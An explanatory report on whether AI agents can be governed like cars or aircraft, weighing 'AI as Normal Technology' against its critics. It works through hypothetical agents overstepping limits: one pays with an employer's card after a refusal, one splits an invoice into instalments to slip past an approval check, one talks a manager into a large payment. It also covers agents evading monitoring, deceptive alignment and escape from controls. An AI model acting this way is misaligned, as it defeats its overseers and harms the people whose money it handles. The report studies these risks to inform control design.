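# Can AI agents be governed like earlier technologies?

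## The claim and what ordinary governance assumes

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and taking actions through software tools or machines. A chatbot might list flights to Lisbon for a person to book, while an agent can book one itself. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (Ning and Ding, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already supply agents that work as software engineers, customer service representatives and personal assistants. Societies have long managed powerful machines and organisations by certifying aircraft, registering cars, auditing companies and making manufacturers pay for defects. This report uses "ordinary governance" to mean these methods, along with inspection, incident investigation, recall and limits on access. People disagree about whether ordinary governance can cope with agents, and much of the disagreement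 is about what an agent has that a car or a power drill lacks.

Suppose a traveller gives an agent access to a mailbox and a payment limit of £600, and asks it only to book a trip to next month's conference in Lisbon. The agent has to work out the steps itself. It reads the mailbox to find the dates, searches for flights and rejects a cheap one that lands after the opening session. The next fare and a hotel together come to £640, so it looks for a cheaper hotel, pays, and files the confirmations.

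Such a system is usually a large language model, the kind of program that runs chatbots, with other software around it. TechInformed, summarising May 2026 guidance from six security agencies in five countries, lists external tools, data sources, memory and planning workflows among the components. Some systems also create sub-agents and give them parts of the task.

Researchers have never agreed on one definition of an AI agent. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) lists seven. The oldest, from a 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it, which would include a thermostat. A much stricter definition from 2023 requires actions that keep contributing to a goal over an extended period, without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance. The travel agent meets that definition. *The 2026 Singapore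 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) goes further and also requires that the system work with little or no human oversight. That requirement seems unhelpful in a discussion of governance, because people decide how much oversight an agent gets, and an agent that must ask before every payment is still an agent.

### Goals, steps and power

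The word "agency" covers having a goal, choosing the steps towards it, and having the power to act, and people often treat these as one thing when they argue about AI.

Having a goal is the least remarkable of them. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton (2025) call a robotic vacuum cleaner a modest kind of agent because it learns the layout of a room and switches itself on when dust builds up. Having a goal in this sense doesn't require beliefs or desires like a person's. Today's agents mostly don't choose their own goals, either. A passenger names the destination or an engineer names the coding task, and the system is free to form sub-goals and carry out plans. Chai and Railton add that this is so "for now", and that the general idea of agency doesn't require the goal to come from outside.

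Agents differ from older software in that they choose their own steps. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call this dimension autonomy and grade it on six levels, adapted from the scale engineers use for self-driving cars. The levels range from a system that acts only as its user dictates to one that performs every task without oversight. A travel-booking agent that finds a flight and then waits for a person to approve the purchase sits in the middle, and one that pays without asking sits higher. People accept this autonomy because they benefit from it. Chai and Railton observe that a driverless taxi would be of little use if the rider had to specify every action on the way. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say an agent can become more autonomous only if outside direction becomes less frequent or weaker.

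Agents also differ in their power to affect the world. A program that recommends share trades and one that executes them may contain the same model and reason equally well, but only the second can directly lose a client's savings. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call this dimension efficacy. They grade it by combining how much an agent can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter, so limited control over physical machinery can rank alongside broader influence that depends on people to act. They sort environments into simulated ones, ones where a human stands between the system and the world, and physical ones where the system handles tangible objects. An agent that spends real money through a website fits none of these well, though Chai and Railton count agents that work through websites and software among the most commercially mature. Even so, the same model can have a very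 different profile depending on the tools and setting that people give it.

The two parties that matter most here are the developer, who builds the model, and the deployer, who puts it to use and sets its permissions. In the example, the deployer might be the traveller or a travel company that runs the service for thousands of customers. Other firms often stand between developer and deployer, such as one that turns the model into an agent product or one that rents out the computers. Casper and colleagues nonetheless conclude that deployers "in practice control what agents can do and under what constraints", especially when the developer has released a system for anyone to run.

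For that decision, security engineers have an old rule, called least privilege, that a program or person gets only the access the task needs. The travel agent needs to read messages about the conference, but it doesn't need access to ten years of correspondence or permission to delete messages. Casper and colleagues show how easily deployers skip the rule. They cite a warning from Huawei's cloud business that OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, runs directly on the host machine with its user's permissions unless it is isolated, so an attacker who takes over the agent also takes over the machine. They also report a refinement from Google, under which permissions should change with the task instead of being fixed once, so the travel agent would have permission to spend money only while making a payment.

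### The claim and its rival

The case for ordinary governance rests on the fact that someone grants an AI agent its power. If an agent can do only what its deployer permits, the law can use familiar rules. It can require deployers to grant few permissions, keep records and pay for damage, and it can require developers to test what they sell. The best-known statement of this position is Narayanan and Kapoor's essay "AI as Normal Technology", which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) restates the central idea that many of the limits on an AI system's power are, and should be, outside the system, so that a cleverer system cannot remove them by improving its own design.

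The claim is that people can govern AI agents by adapting the tools they already use for other technologies and organisations, without inventing a new kind of control.

On the strongest rival view, people do hand over the power, but this doesn't settle much, because a system that chooses its own means can work around limits that hold for passive tools. Suppose the traveller's card has a £600 limit and refuses the payment because the last seats to Lisbon cost £700. A poorly designed agent might treat the refusal as one more obstacle, find the number of the employer's card in an old message, and pay with that. The £600 limit still applies to the first card, but nobody had thought to limit the agent's use of other cards. Chai and Railton describe more serious versions of the same pattern, in which an agent forms sub-plans to protect itself from interruption, behaves deceptively when it detects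 monitoring, or quietly diverts resources to itself. None of these requires a malicious goal, because each can be a useful step towards a harmless one.

How often this happens is an empirical question that a list of possible behaviours can't answer. But the concern is no longer confined to philosophers. Casper and colleagues, with input from more than 100 contributors in 13 countries, write that AI behaviour which undermines control has become a major challenge to safety testing in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, so there is now a real case as well as the invented one.

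In terms of the three senses of agency, the two sides disagree about whether an agent's skill at choosing steps can give it power that nobody granted. If it can't, or if good security controls can prevent it, the precedents from cars and aircraft apply fairly well. Otherwise, the permissions set under least privilege show what the deployer meant to allow but are a less reliable guide to what the agent can do.

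Two technical responses to this problem are alignment and control. Alignment means making a system's own goals and conduct match what its developers and users intend. Control means limiting and correcting what the system can do from outside, whatever its goals. An agent that leaves the employer's card alone is well aligned on that point if it does so because its training taught it that the traveller would object, and under control if it does so because a filter hid the message. By the definition in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, a misaligned system acts against the intent of its developer or user, so the agent that used the card was misaligned even though it booked the trip the traveller asked for.

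Ordinary governance relies mainly on control because an inspector can check a list of permissions with more confidence than anyone can yet check a goal.

Chai and Railton object to the way people usually frame both alignment and control. Some designers and users have bad purposes, and an agent perfectly aligned with such a person and fully under their control makes nobody safer. Chai and Railton would prefer agents to develop some capacity of their own to recognise danger and restrain themselves in light of ethical principles, much as children do. They are right that safety requires more than obedience to the user. But their objection applies less to ordinary governance, which has always assumed that some owners are reckless or criminal, and they themselves want standards and testing for agents as for other potentially dangerous products. Their proposal also creates a problem, because an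 agent with enough independent judgement to refuse a bad owner may have enough to refuse an inspector.

### Five conditions

Governments can manage cars because cars meet five conditions that traffic law seldom has to state: someone is responsible for the car, the limits on it hold, its failures are visible, tests predict how it will behave, and people can stop and correct it. These conditions are an analytical standard, not a list from any statute, and this report uses them to judge the cases that follow, from aircraft certification to the agent incidents of 2026.

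The first condition is that someone can be held answerable. Police can trace a number plate to a registered keeper, who may be neither the driver nor the owner but gives them a name to start from. Responsibility for an agent is harder to assign because it is spread along a chain of firms. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), listed "accountability gaps" among the new risks when it announced the guidance of May 2026. Ning and Ding argue that the problem lies deeper, in how the law sorts entities into things and persons. They add that product liability assumes manufacturers control what they make, which becomes less true as systems adapt after sale. For most agents today, the dispute seems to be over which party should pay, since the traveller, the travel company and the developer can all be found. The condition fails outright only when nobody can trace an agent to any of them.

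The next condition is that the technology has limits. A car needs fuel and a passable surface, and if a locked gate keeps it out, it doesn't look for another way in. CISA's notice also names privilege escalation, in which a program or intruder gains more access than anyone granted. The rival claim's strongest challenge is to this condition of limits.

A car crash is easy to detect without special records because it leaves wreckage, often an injured person, and usually an insurance claim. Some of an agent's failures are just as easy to notice, such as a ticket booked to the wrong city, but a private message forwarded to a stranger may never come to light. Because a long chain of actions can also be hard to reconstruct afterwards, Casper and colleagues ask for logs that record each tool the agent used, its inputs and outputs, and the plans the agent rejected.

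Regulators test cars by driving a sample vehicle under set conditions and inferring how millions of others will behave. That inference can fail, as it did in the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, when the company's diesel cars were found to contain software that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution for its duration. Engineers had added that software, but some AI models can now distinguish a test from real use and change their behaviour without any such addition, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for the scientific assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

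A more mundane problem, which may matter as often, is that agents can change after they are tested. A car leaves the factory in roughly the form that regulators tested, but a deployer can give an agent new tools at any time, and the earlier test results may no longer apply. Car safety also depends on testing drivers, and Chai and Railton complain that hardly anyone has asked what people should learn before using capable agents.

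The last condition is that people can stop a technology and correct its faults. A driver can brake, the police can impound a car, and the manufacturer can recall a model with a faulty airbag. heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the assessment led by Bengio, reports scientists' concern that autonomous systems make it harder for people to step in and limit damage. This is partly because an agent can finish a harmful sequence of actions before anyone reads the alert. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can correct it for every customer at once, which no car recall has done. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can keep and run a copy, and no recall will reach them all.

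Cars fall short of these conditions every day. Drivers flee accidents, brakes fail, and tests miss defects. Road safety survives because these failures are mostly independent. Bad brakes, for example, do not also make a car harder to identify or help it pass inspection. An agent's failures could happen together, because the same ability to choose unforeseen means that might take it past a limit might also help it conceal this, pass the next test and avoid being switched off. So a case in which one condition failed while the other four held is much weaker evidence against ordinary governance than a case in which several failed at once from the same cause.

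## The essay "AI as Normal Technology"

"AI as Normal Technology," an April 2025 essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains that its title stands for three statements: a description of AI today, a prediction about its foreseeable future, and a prescription for how people should treat it. Events could refute the prediction that people can keep control of AI. A reader who thinks that prediction far too hopeful may still accept the prescription that people should keep control, along with most of the precautions Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

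The word "normal" has misled people. In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor write that "AI as Technology" would have been the better title in an ideal world. They compare AI with electricity and expect profound effects, many of them unpredictable. They note that few observers foresaw how many people would take up AI companions. They also do not predict that AI will stop improving. They expect AI to change society slowly even if its capabilities keep growing fast, so they found it strange that interest in the essay surged when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people.

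### The argument in six premises

Narayanan and Kapoor set out to state a worldview and left most counterarguments unanswered, so any numbered version of their argument is a reconstruction. The part about control runs roughly like this:

1. What makes an AI system dangerous is its power, meaning its ability to change its environment, and not its intelligence as such.
2. AI capabilities will probably go on increasing indefinitely, but people can stop a capable system from gaining enough power to cause a catastrophe.
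3. In most tasks that matter, AI alone will not do meaningfully better than people who work with AI.
4. People already have many ways to limit a system from outside, and these work even if nobody has solved alignment.
5. Deployers will use them, because safety concerns slow the adoption of AI in high-stakes work, regulators can demand controls, and poorly controlled systems lose money.
6. When controls fail anyway, defences elsewhere in society can limit the damage.

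The conclusion is that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

Narayanan and Kapoor shift the focus from intelligence to power by comparing modern humans with their ancestors. Modern humans have much the same bodies and brains as people who lived before technology, yet their knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that greater capability leads to a loss of control only by way of greater power. People can therefore try to stop capability from leading to power, or power from leading to a loss of control. Those who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can keep power from a very capable system, so they work on alignment, in the hope that a powerful system will not act against people. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep the system from gaining that power.

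This fits today's agents well unless they gain power that nobody granted, as the travel agent did with the employer's card. The third premise serves mainly to rule out more skilful ways of gaining such power, such as talking a clerk into handing over a password or finding a flaw that no one else has noticed. "AI as Normal Technology" itself says that control is much easier if AI does not surpass people who use AI, and critics attack the essay hardest on that point.

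### Controls on a payments agent

Narayanan and Kapoor criticize discussions of control for focusing on two methods, which the pair see as opposite extremes. One relies on alignment, leaving safety decisions to the AI while it runs. The other requires a person to approve every action. They see a limited role for both. A model that writes a persuasive email can't tell whether the user wants it for marketing or fraud, and giving it enough personal data to judge would create a new security risk. Requiring approval for every action removes most of the benefit of automation, so either the reviewer ends up approving without looking or the system loses out to a less careful competitor.

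*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the forecast scenario "AI 2027", describes the first extreme differently, as "boxing" a superintelligence, or sealing it off from the world. "AI as Normal Technology" mentions a giant brain in a box, but as a frightening picture of the control problem that its authors think rests on a mistake. A sealed system would also be no use as an agent, because it couldn't act in the world, even to pay a bill.

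Most of the controls the essay proposes come from engineering and computer security. Suppose a furniture wholesaler uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads emailed invoices, matches each to an order and sends the money, making about 80 payments a day that average £500. In the first version, it logs in as the finance director and has access to an account holding £2 million, which one forged invoice could empty.

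The wholesaler starts with least privilege. It gives the agent a separate account, tops this up to £50,000 each morning, and allows payments only to suppliers on an approved list the agent cannot edit. The most it can now lose in a day is £50,000. This helps meet the condition that limits hold, provided the agent can't get back into the director's account.

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that code meets its specification for every possible input, whereas a test tries only some. The wholesaler can't prove that a language model will judge every invoice correctly, but it can prove things about the short program that passes the model's requests to the bank. Suppose a manager must approve any payment above £5,000, and an engineer proves that the program never releases a larger payment without approval. The agent then receives a £12,000 invoice while the manager is on holiday, and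 pays it in three instalments of £4,000. The proof was sound, but the specification should have applied the limit to the total paid on each invoice. Verification helps enforce limits and makes behaviour more predictable, but only to the extent that the specification captures what the company wants.

An audit checks, before deployment or at intervals, how well the system meets its stated goals. Here an auditor could run last year's invoices through the agent with 200 forgeries mixed in, and count how many forgeries it pays. This helps meet the condition that testing predicts behaviour, and because the auditor signs the result, the company has someone to question later. "AI as Normal Technology" warns that such tests can mislead. Epic, a medical software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its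 inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help predict the disease because the doctor already suspects it. The wholesaler's agent could fail in the same way if every genuine invoice in the archive carried a clerk's "checked" stamp and new ones arrived without it.

After the test, monitoring software tracks the agent's payments and alerts a person when they depart from the usual pattern, for instance when one supplier's total triples in a week. This makes failures visible and needs a person's attention only occasionally, but someone has to read the alert in time.

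A circuit breaker automatically stops all payments if the agent tries to pay out more than £15,000 in an hour. Stock markets adopted new breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part. A fail-safe deals with malfunctions. If the list of approved suppliers fails to load, for example, the agent pays nobody until it does. Both help meet the condition that people can stop a system, but neither recovers money that has already gone. To address this, the essay borrows the idea of reversible actions from the study of how people use computers. The wholesaler could hold each payment for a day before the bank releases it.

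Together these measures cut the largest sudden loss from £2 million to £15,000, or to almost nothing if someone checks the held payments. They do less to limit small, steady losses. An agent that overpaid one supplier by £30 a day would not trip a breaker and might not trigger an alert, so the company would have to rely on the next audit to catch it.

These controls do least to meet the condition that someone is answerable. "AI as Normal Technology" leaves that mostly to law and gives developers and deployers the main responsibility for preventing accidents.

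The controls also help with the worry that an agent's failures might all happen together. Because they sit outside the model, an agent that fools the auditor still has only £50,000 to spend, and the breaker can still stop it. But the controls stay independent of the agent only while it can't change them, so least privilege protects the other controls as well as the money. If the wholesaler lets the agent edit the supplier list, the breaker's threshold and its own logs, perhaps to save staff time, one fault can defeat several defences at once.

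Few people in this debate object to such measures for present systems. AI Futures Project accepts them for AI near human level and doubts only that they would work on far more capable AI. In November 2025 the two camps issued a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. In it, they agree that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, that current AI should not have autonomous control of critical systems, and that developers need controls that do not depend on alignment.

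### Why deployers would use them

Even good controls may go unused, but Narayanan and Kapoor think safety concerns already slow the adoption of AI where mistakes could do serious harm. They had previously listed about 50 uses of machine learning that predict people's behaviour in order to make decisions about them, such as predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still used simple, decades-old statistical methods, and none used the kind of model behind today's chatbots. Complex models are harder to test, and regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which supervises medical devices, often enforce caution. Driverless cars took more than two decades to develop, partly because safety limited how much companies could expand each round of driving on real roads.

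AI Futures Project replies that these are the most careful adopters, and that the pace of adoption depends on the most aggressive ones. A hospital that buys a sepsis predictor holds meetings and trains its staff, but a doctor can open ChatGPT without asking anyone. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor respond with an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors in 2024 had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. They add that a doctor who asks for a second opinion still makes the decision and can still face a malpractice claim.

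The two figures differ too much to show how much doctors relied on chatbots, and both predate the agents of 2026. Still, the critics are right that people can start using a new tool for serious work without going through the institution that would have added the controls. For example, an accounts clerk who connects a personal agent to the company's bank login bypasses the auditor, the monitor and the circuit breaker.

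Unreliability may slow adoption more than institutional caution does. Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July keynote to machine-learning researchers, reports that models released by three leading companies over about two years became much more accurate on test tasks, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy may succeed at the same 70% of tasks every time, or it may fail at any task three times in ten. The wholesaler could give the first kind only the invoices it handles well, but could hardly leave the second kind alone with a bank account. Narayanan concludes that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working in high-stakes settings, and running without people. Companies can use this limit to judge which agents will work well, but it doesn't stop them from deploying the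 others. The keynote mentions firms that rushed to automate and are now discovering the consequences.

The next argument for optimism is that companies lose money when they are careless. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to prevent most careless uses of AI, because poorly controlled AI will be "too error prone to make business sense", and they expect regulation to fill the gaps. They point out that competition on price and speed has damaged safety before, in steamboats, mines, meatpacking and early aviation. In each case companies had pushed the cost of accidents onto other people, and they stopped sacrificing safety to compete once regulation made them bear that cost.

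The modern example in "AI as Normal Technology" is the driverless car. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, led the industry, while Cruise lost its licence and was about to close, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. "AI as Normal Technology" argues that the companies' safety records helped cause these outcomes. But four companies, counting Tesla, are a small sample, and a regulator revoked Cruise's licence, so the example supports ordinary governance better than leaving matters to the market.

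"AI as Normal Technology" also offers its own, more useful counterexample. Social media companies arguably neglected safety for years, and neither customers nor regulators punished them much. The essay's explanation is that people can usually see what went wrong in a car crash and whom to blame, whereas researchers still disagree about what recommendation algorithms do to their users. Commercial penalties therefore work only where failures are visible and someone is answerable, two of the conditions that the controls are supposed to help secure. The wholesaler will fix an agent that loses £15,000 of the wholesaler's money. But if the agent sends a supplier's bank details to a stranger, the supplier bears the loss and may never learn the cause, so the wholesaler has much less reason to pay for monitoring.

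Narayanan and Kapoor concede that people will always be tempted to let AI complete larger tasks without supervision, but they expect the resulting errors to limit this. They leave military AI out of their analysis.

### Speculative risk

The essay's critics worry most about catastrophic misalignment, in which a misaligned system does harm on the scale of a civilisation. Narayanan and Kapoor call this by far the most speculative risk they discuss. By "speculative" they mean that people don't know whether the true size of the risk is zero, and that further observation could tell them. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and better measurements then settled whether it was on course to hit. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with a 10% estimate of the chance of nuclear war in the next decade, which mostly reflects how unpredictable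 events are and which more observation is unlikely to resolve.

"AI as Normal Technology" classes misalignment with the asteroid because research can check the assumptions behind the claim that it is a risk. The standard illustration is the "paperclip maximiser", an imagined AI that is asked to make as many paperclips as possible and seizes the world's resources to do so. The essay answers that no organisation would give such a system so much power at the start. If a robot was sent to get paperclips quickly and it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They would therefore find the fault in a small task before trusting the robot with a large one.

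The obvious gap in this reply is deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in small tasks and badly once it has power. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models had already shown some deception. They call it "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", because developers can examine a model's internals, use other AI to detect deception, and rely on defences outside the model. Those are good reasons to keep working on it, but step-by-step trust depends on early behaviour predicting later behaviour, which it does not do in a deceptive system.

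AI Futures Project objects that the line between speculative and other risks is incoherent. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%, and in another exercise two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. Anyone with perfect foreknowledge would give both nuclear war and AI catastrophe a probability of either 0% or 100%. AI Futures Project also argues that "AI as Normal Technology" takes some risks very seriously, such as AI eroding social trust, that would count as speculative by the same test. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critique from May 2026, accepts the distinction for the sake of argument but classes AI risk as not speculative, because the outcome depends on billions of decisions about how to use AI and no single measurement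 could settle it.

Calling the distinction "incoherent" seems too strong, because not knowing whether a danger exists is different from not knowing when a familiar danger will strike. But the difference is little help in deciding how much to worry. Astronomers kept measuring the asteroid YR4 even though the risk was speculative.

The critics' other objection is therefore the better one. Being unsure whether something is dangerous is no reason to act as though it were safe. AI Futures Project recalls that in early March 2020, some people discounted the chance of a COVID-19 pandemic because the forecast required unproven assumptions, including that the virus would spread outside China as it had inside. Narayanan and Kapoor don't quite recommend treating uncertain dangers this way, and the critics admit to inferring the advice. The essay recommends that governments make reducing uncertainty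 a priority and fund research on AI risks. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting people's freedom based on probability estimates that, in their view, are unsound.

### Resilience

Their alternative is resilience, which they define, following Marchant and Stevens, as the capacity of a system to deal with harm. Precautionary laws restrict a technology before it hurts anyone, and liability laws make someone pay afterwards. Resilience policies prepare in advance so that a shock is less likely to cause harm, and any harm is less severe. In the wholesaler's case, the bank could check that the name on an account matches the supplier's before it releases any money. This check works equally well against a human fraudster, a fraudster with an AI model, and a misaligned agent, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect defences against misuse to protect people from misalignment as well. Such defences are needed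 because slow adoption does not protect people from criminals. As Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), an attacker can do harm without reorganising a company first.

Much of the programme in "AI as Normal Technology" would help whatever AI turns out to be, including early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. The essay also favours competition among developers, several regulators instead of one, and the open release of models, but acknowledges the risk that these could make a superintelligent system harder to control. It rejects what it calls nonproliferation, meaning attempts to confine powerful AI to a few developers through licences, export controls or bans on open release. It argues that the knowledge needed to build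 such AI is already too widespread for this to work, and that a world relying on a few models would share their weaknesses, as when computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines that ran Windows.

Open release lets more people study a model and defend themselves with it, but it fits awkwardly with ordinary governance because released copies cannot be recalled. A government that chooses it gives up some of its ability to stop and correct a system in exchange for being better prepared when something goes wrong. AI Futures Project makes a similar point by asking whether a state could more easily tighten sanctions on terrorist groups in a world with a few large banks or one with thousands of cryptocurrencies. The law professor Paul Ohm, who mostly admires the two authors' work, writes in a 2026 review for Jotwell that they lean on resilience as a catch-all and say too little about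 how AI will strengthen companies that are already too powerful. Corporate power matters to their argument because a company that can shape the rules can also avoid the consequences of its failures.

Ohm also credits the word "normal" with putting the burden of proof on those who say that AI is unlike every earlier technology. That seems a fair place to start if some evidence could meet that burden, but the guide makes it hard to see what would. Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis almost tautological and say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's view of it. But in a footnote they admit that the whole thesis may be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems learn to improve themselves repeatedly. In the joint statement published by Asterisk they go further and agree that their view will have failed, or stopped being useful, if developers build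 and deploy "strong AGI" within a decade, meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans. This demanding test may come too late for the governance of agents, since an agent far less capable than that can get around a payment limit.

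## The dispute over superhuman ability

The wholesaler's separate account, supplier list and circuit breaker could contain an agent as skilled as a good clerk or a competent thief, but they might not contain one that could out-plan the finance director, persuade a manager and find flaws in the bank's software everyone else had missed. Superhuman strategic ability means being better at planning, persuasion and outwitting opponents than the best human teams with ordinary tools. If ordinary governance works only while AI lacks this ability, the case for it depends on a forecast about AI research that no safety engineer or lawmaker can guarantee.

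### Thieves and spies

AI Futures Project accepts outside controls only while AI is close to human level, and values them because they give people time to find something better. In its forecast scenario, a mediocre control system is one reason humanity survives. The project also grants that such controls might work indefinitely if AI stayed as limited as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

It explains its doubts about far more capable AI with a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divided the people who might attack a computer into Mossad (the Israeli intelligence service) and everyone else. A good password and some caution about strange emails will stop everyone except Mossad, which could swap the owner's phone for a deadly copy instead of guessing the password.

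The joke relies on three assumptions of ordinary computer security. Defenders assume they know who is on their side, so they don't worry that their own spam filter is working against them. They assume that no attacker will spend as much on one target as a state would. They also assume that attackers can't change the law, so a hacker may avoid arrest but will never get hacking legalised. Counter-espionage can't rely on these assumptions. The CIA presumably has excellent passwords, but it still has to worry about whether an employee is a Russian spy. AI Futures Project compares alignment to that worry and argues that a very capable AI would be an adversary like Mossad.

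At the furniture wholesaler, a manager must approve any payment above £5,000. Such an agent could get £40,000 approved with every control working as designed. It could write the manager a convincing account of a supplier in trouble and time it for a busy Friday.

The comparison explains well why controls might fail, but it is less helpful about what to do instead. Intelligence agencies can't read minds either. They vet their staff, and they also apply least privilege by dividing up secrets so that one traitor can't reveal everything. AI Futures Project says its strategy is to avoid giving Mossad a reason to attack. That is a sensible aim, but developers can't yet check a model's goals well enough to know whether they have achieved it. A company that can neither contain an agent nor check its loyalty has a good reason not to use it at all, and regulators already refuse permission to use some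 aircraft and medicines.

### How much room there is above human teams

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people get their power from tools and institutions, and can add AI to both. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they deny that AI is in any useful sense more intelligent than people acting with its help. They accept that machines beat people at chess, and that a person working with a chess program can do little better than defer to it. But they attribute this to speed, which they think matters in few real jobs. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the tasks that require it and people stay in charge of the whole system.

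Narayanan and Kapoor think that in many other fields people are already close to a limit set by chance. Forecasters, for example, often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no event is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose the available evidence supports exactly a 70% chance that a government will win re-election. A perfect forecaster says 70% and can expect a score of 0.21, while a human team that says 60% can expect 0.22. A machine can therefore improve on the team's expected score by at most 0.01. Narayanan and Kapoor call the remaining 0.21 "irreducible error".

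But the size of that remainder depends on the evidence a forecaster has. Someone who had read every local newspaper in the country might have good grounds for saying 90%, and the expected score would then be 0.09. A forecaster who can take in more evidence may therefore be able to reduce error that others can't.

AI Futures Project agrees that a limit exists but sees "no reason to place this at the human level". People have misjudged the limit before. In 1980, they would have placed it at the level of professional pundits. Philip Tetlock began formal research on forecasting around 1985 and later identified "superforecasters", a small group who beat the previous best. In 2010, people would have placed the limit at the level of individual superforecasters, but around 2015 Metaculus found better ways to combine many people's estimates. AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen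 example and that the remaining room for improvement may be small. The history also gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support, because each advance came from people with better methods and tools.

### The predictions in late 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor drew two predictions from this view. They predicted that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting elections and other geopolitical events, above all when those people work in teams and have "simple automated tools" to help them. They made the same prediction about "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

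The forecasting prediction still held in the spring of 2026. By then the Forecasting Research Institute, which compares models with people, had found that language models beat the median member of the public but trailed superforecasters by about 20%. Its straight-line projection had the models matching superforecasters by the middle of 2027. That would not refute the prediction, which concerns human teams with tools and allows AI to be slightly better. But the prediction's wording is open to dispute. If a "simple" tool can include the latest model, a team can copy the model's answer and never do worse. The essay also admits that it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration, meaning stated probabilities that don't match how often things happen.

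The persuasion prediction is harder to judge. Many experiments measure whether people change their minds when they have little or nothing at stake. The essay criticises one study for this, because it asked people only whether they believed a claim or would give a £20 bonus to charity. The same criticism applies to a controlled experiment from 2025 in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, was usually more persuasive than human debaters. Critics also point to suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. The stakes in those cases were far higher, but the cases don't show how a chatbot compares with a trained human manipulator. For a proper test, researchers would have to try to talk people into real losses, which few ethics boards would allow.

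The comparison may also set too high a threshold for governance. Human fraudsters already persuade people to empty their savings accounts. An agent no more persuasive than a competent fraudster would cause serious trouble if it could telephone a thousand accounts clerks at once, and this would not disprove the prediction.

A looser forecast in the essay has fared worse. Narayanan and Kapoor expected "relatively few real-world cognitive tasks" in which AI could "blow past human performance" as it does in chess. AI models have since proved mathematical results that people had tried and failed to prove for years, and speed alone doesn't seem to explain this. Mathematics is a large exception to the forecast, and security research may be another, though "relatively few" could still turn out to be right.

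### Three versions of the claim

People who say that ordinary governance can handle AI agents may mean any of these:

- It works however capable AI becomes.
- It works as long as teams of people with tools keep pace with AI.
- It works until AI begins to improve itself.

The claim that this kind of governance works at any level of ability doesn't depend on a forecast about AI, but it does require limits that no amount of skill can get around. Some limits come close. For example, a proof that the wholesaler's payment program never releases more than £5,000 without approval holds however capable the agent is. But a person gives the approval and another person wrote the specification, so the claim also requires people who can't be deceived and specifications without gaps.

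Narayanan and Kapoor's essay in effect defends a weaker claim, that people who use AI can keep pace with it. Their confidence that people can control AI depends on this, and "especially" on superhuman persuasion proving to be "an unfounded concern".

Equal performance is not enough to support that claim. A chess player who copies every move from a program plays as well as the program but has no control over the game. To keep control of an agent, people have to understand enough to notice when their AI adviser is wrong. The defenders also need to have the tools, and a wholesaler with one part-time computer contractor is less capable than the best human team. The tools must be trustworthy too. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that simpler, more reliable AI systems could oversee more capable ones. That works as long as the simpler system can follow what the more capable one is doing. Once only an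 equally capable AI can do so, the wholesaler depends on that AI's alignment, and outside control no longer provides an independent defence.

Narayanan's July 2026 keynote in Seoul, *What will be left for us to work on?*, comes closest to the claim about self-improvement. It calls the normal-technology framework correct and useful "unless and until" a future discontinuity makes AI's effects unlike those of the past. Its example is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. Narayanan takes the possibility seriously but isn't "particularly losing sleep over it", and argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

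AI may well change work slowly, because companies take years to reorganise around a new technology. But slow adoption is less reassuring about control. AI Futures Project expects AI companies to be among the first to use each new model, since they face little regulation and know how to use it. An agent that can escape its limits could therefore do so inside the company that built it, long before other businesses adopt it.

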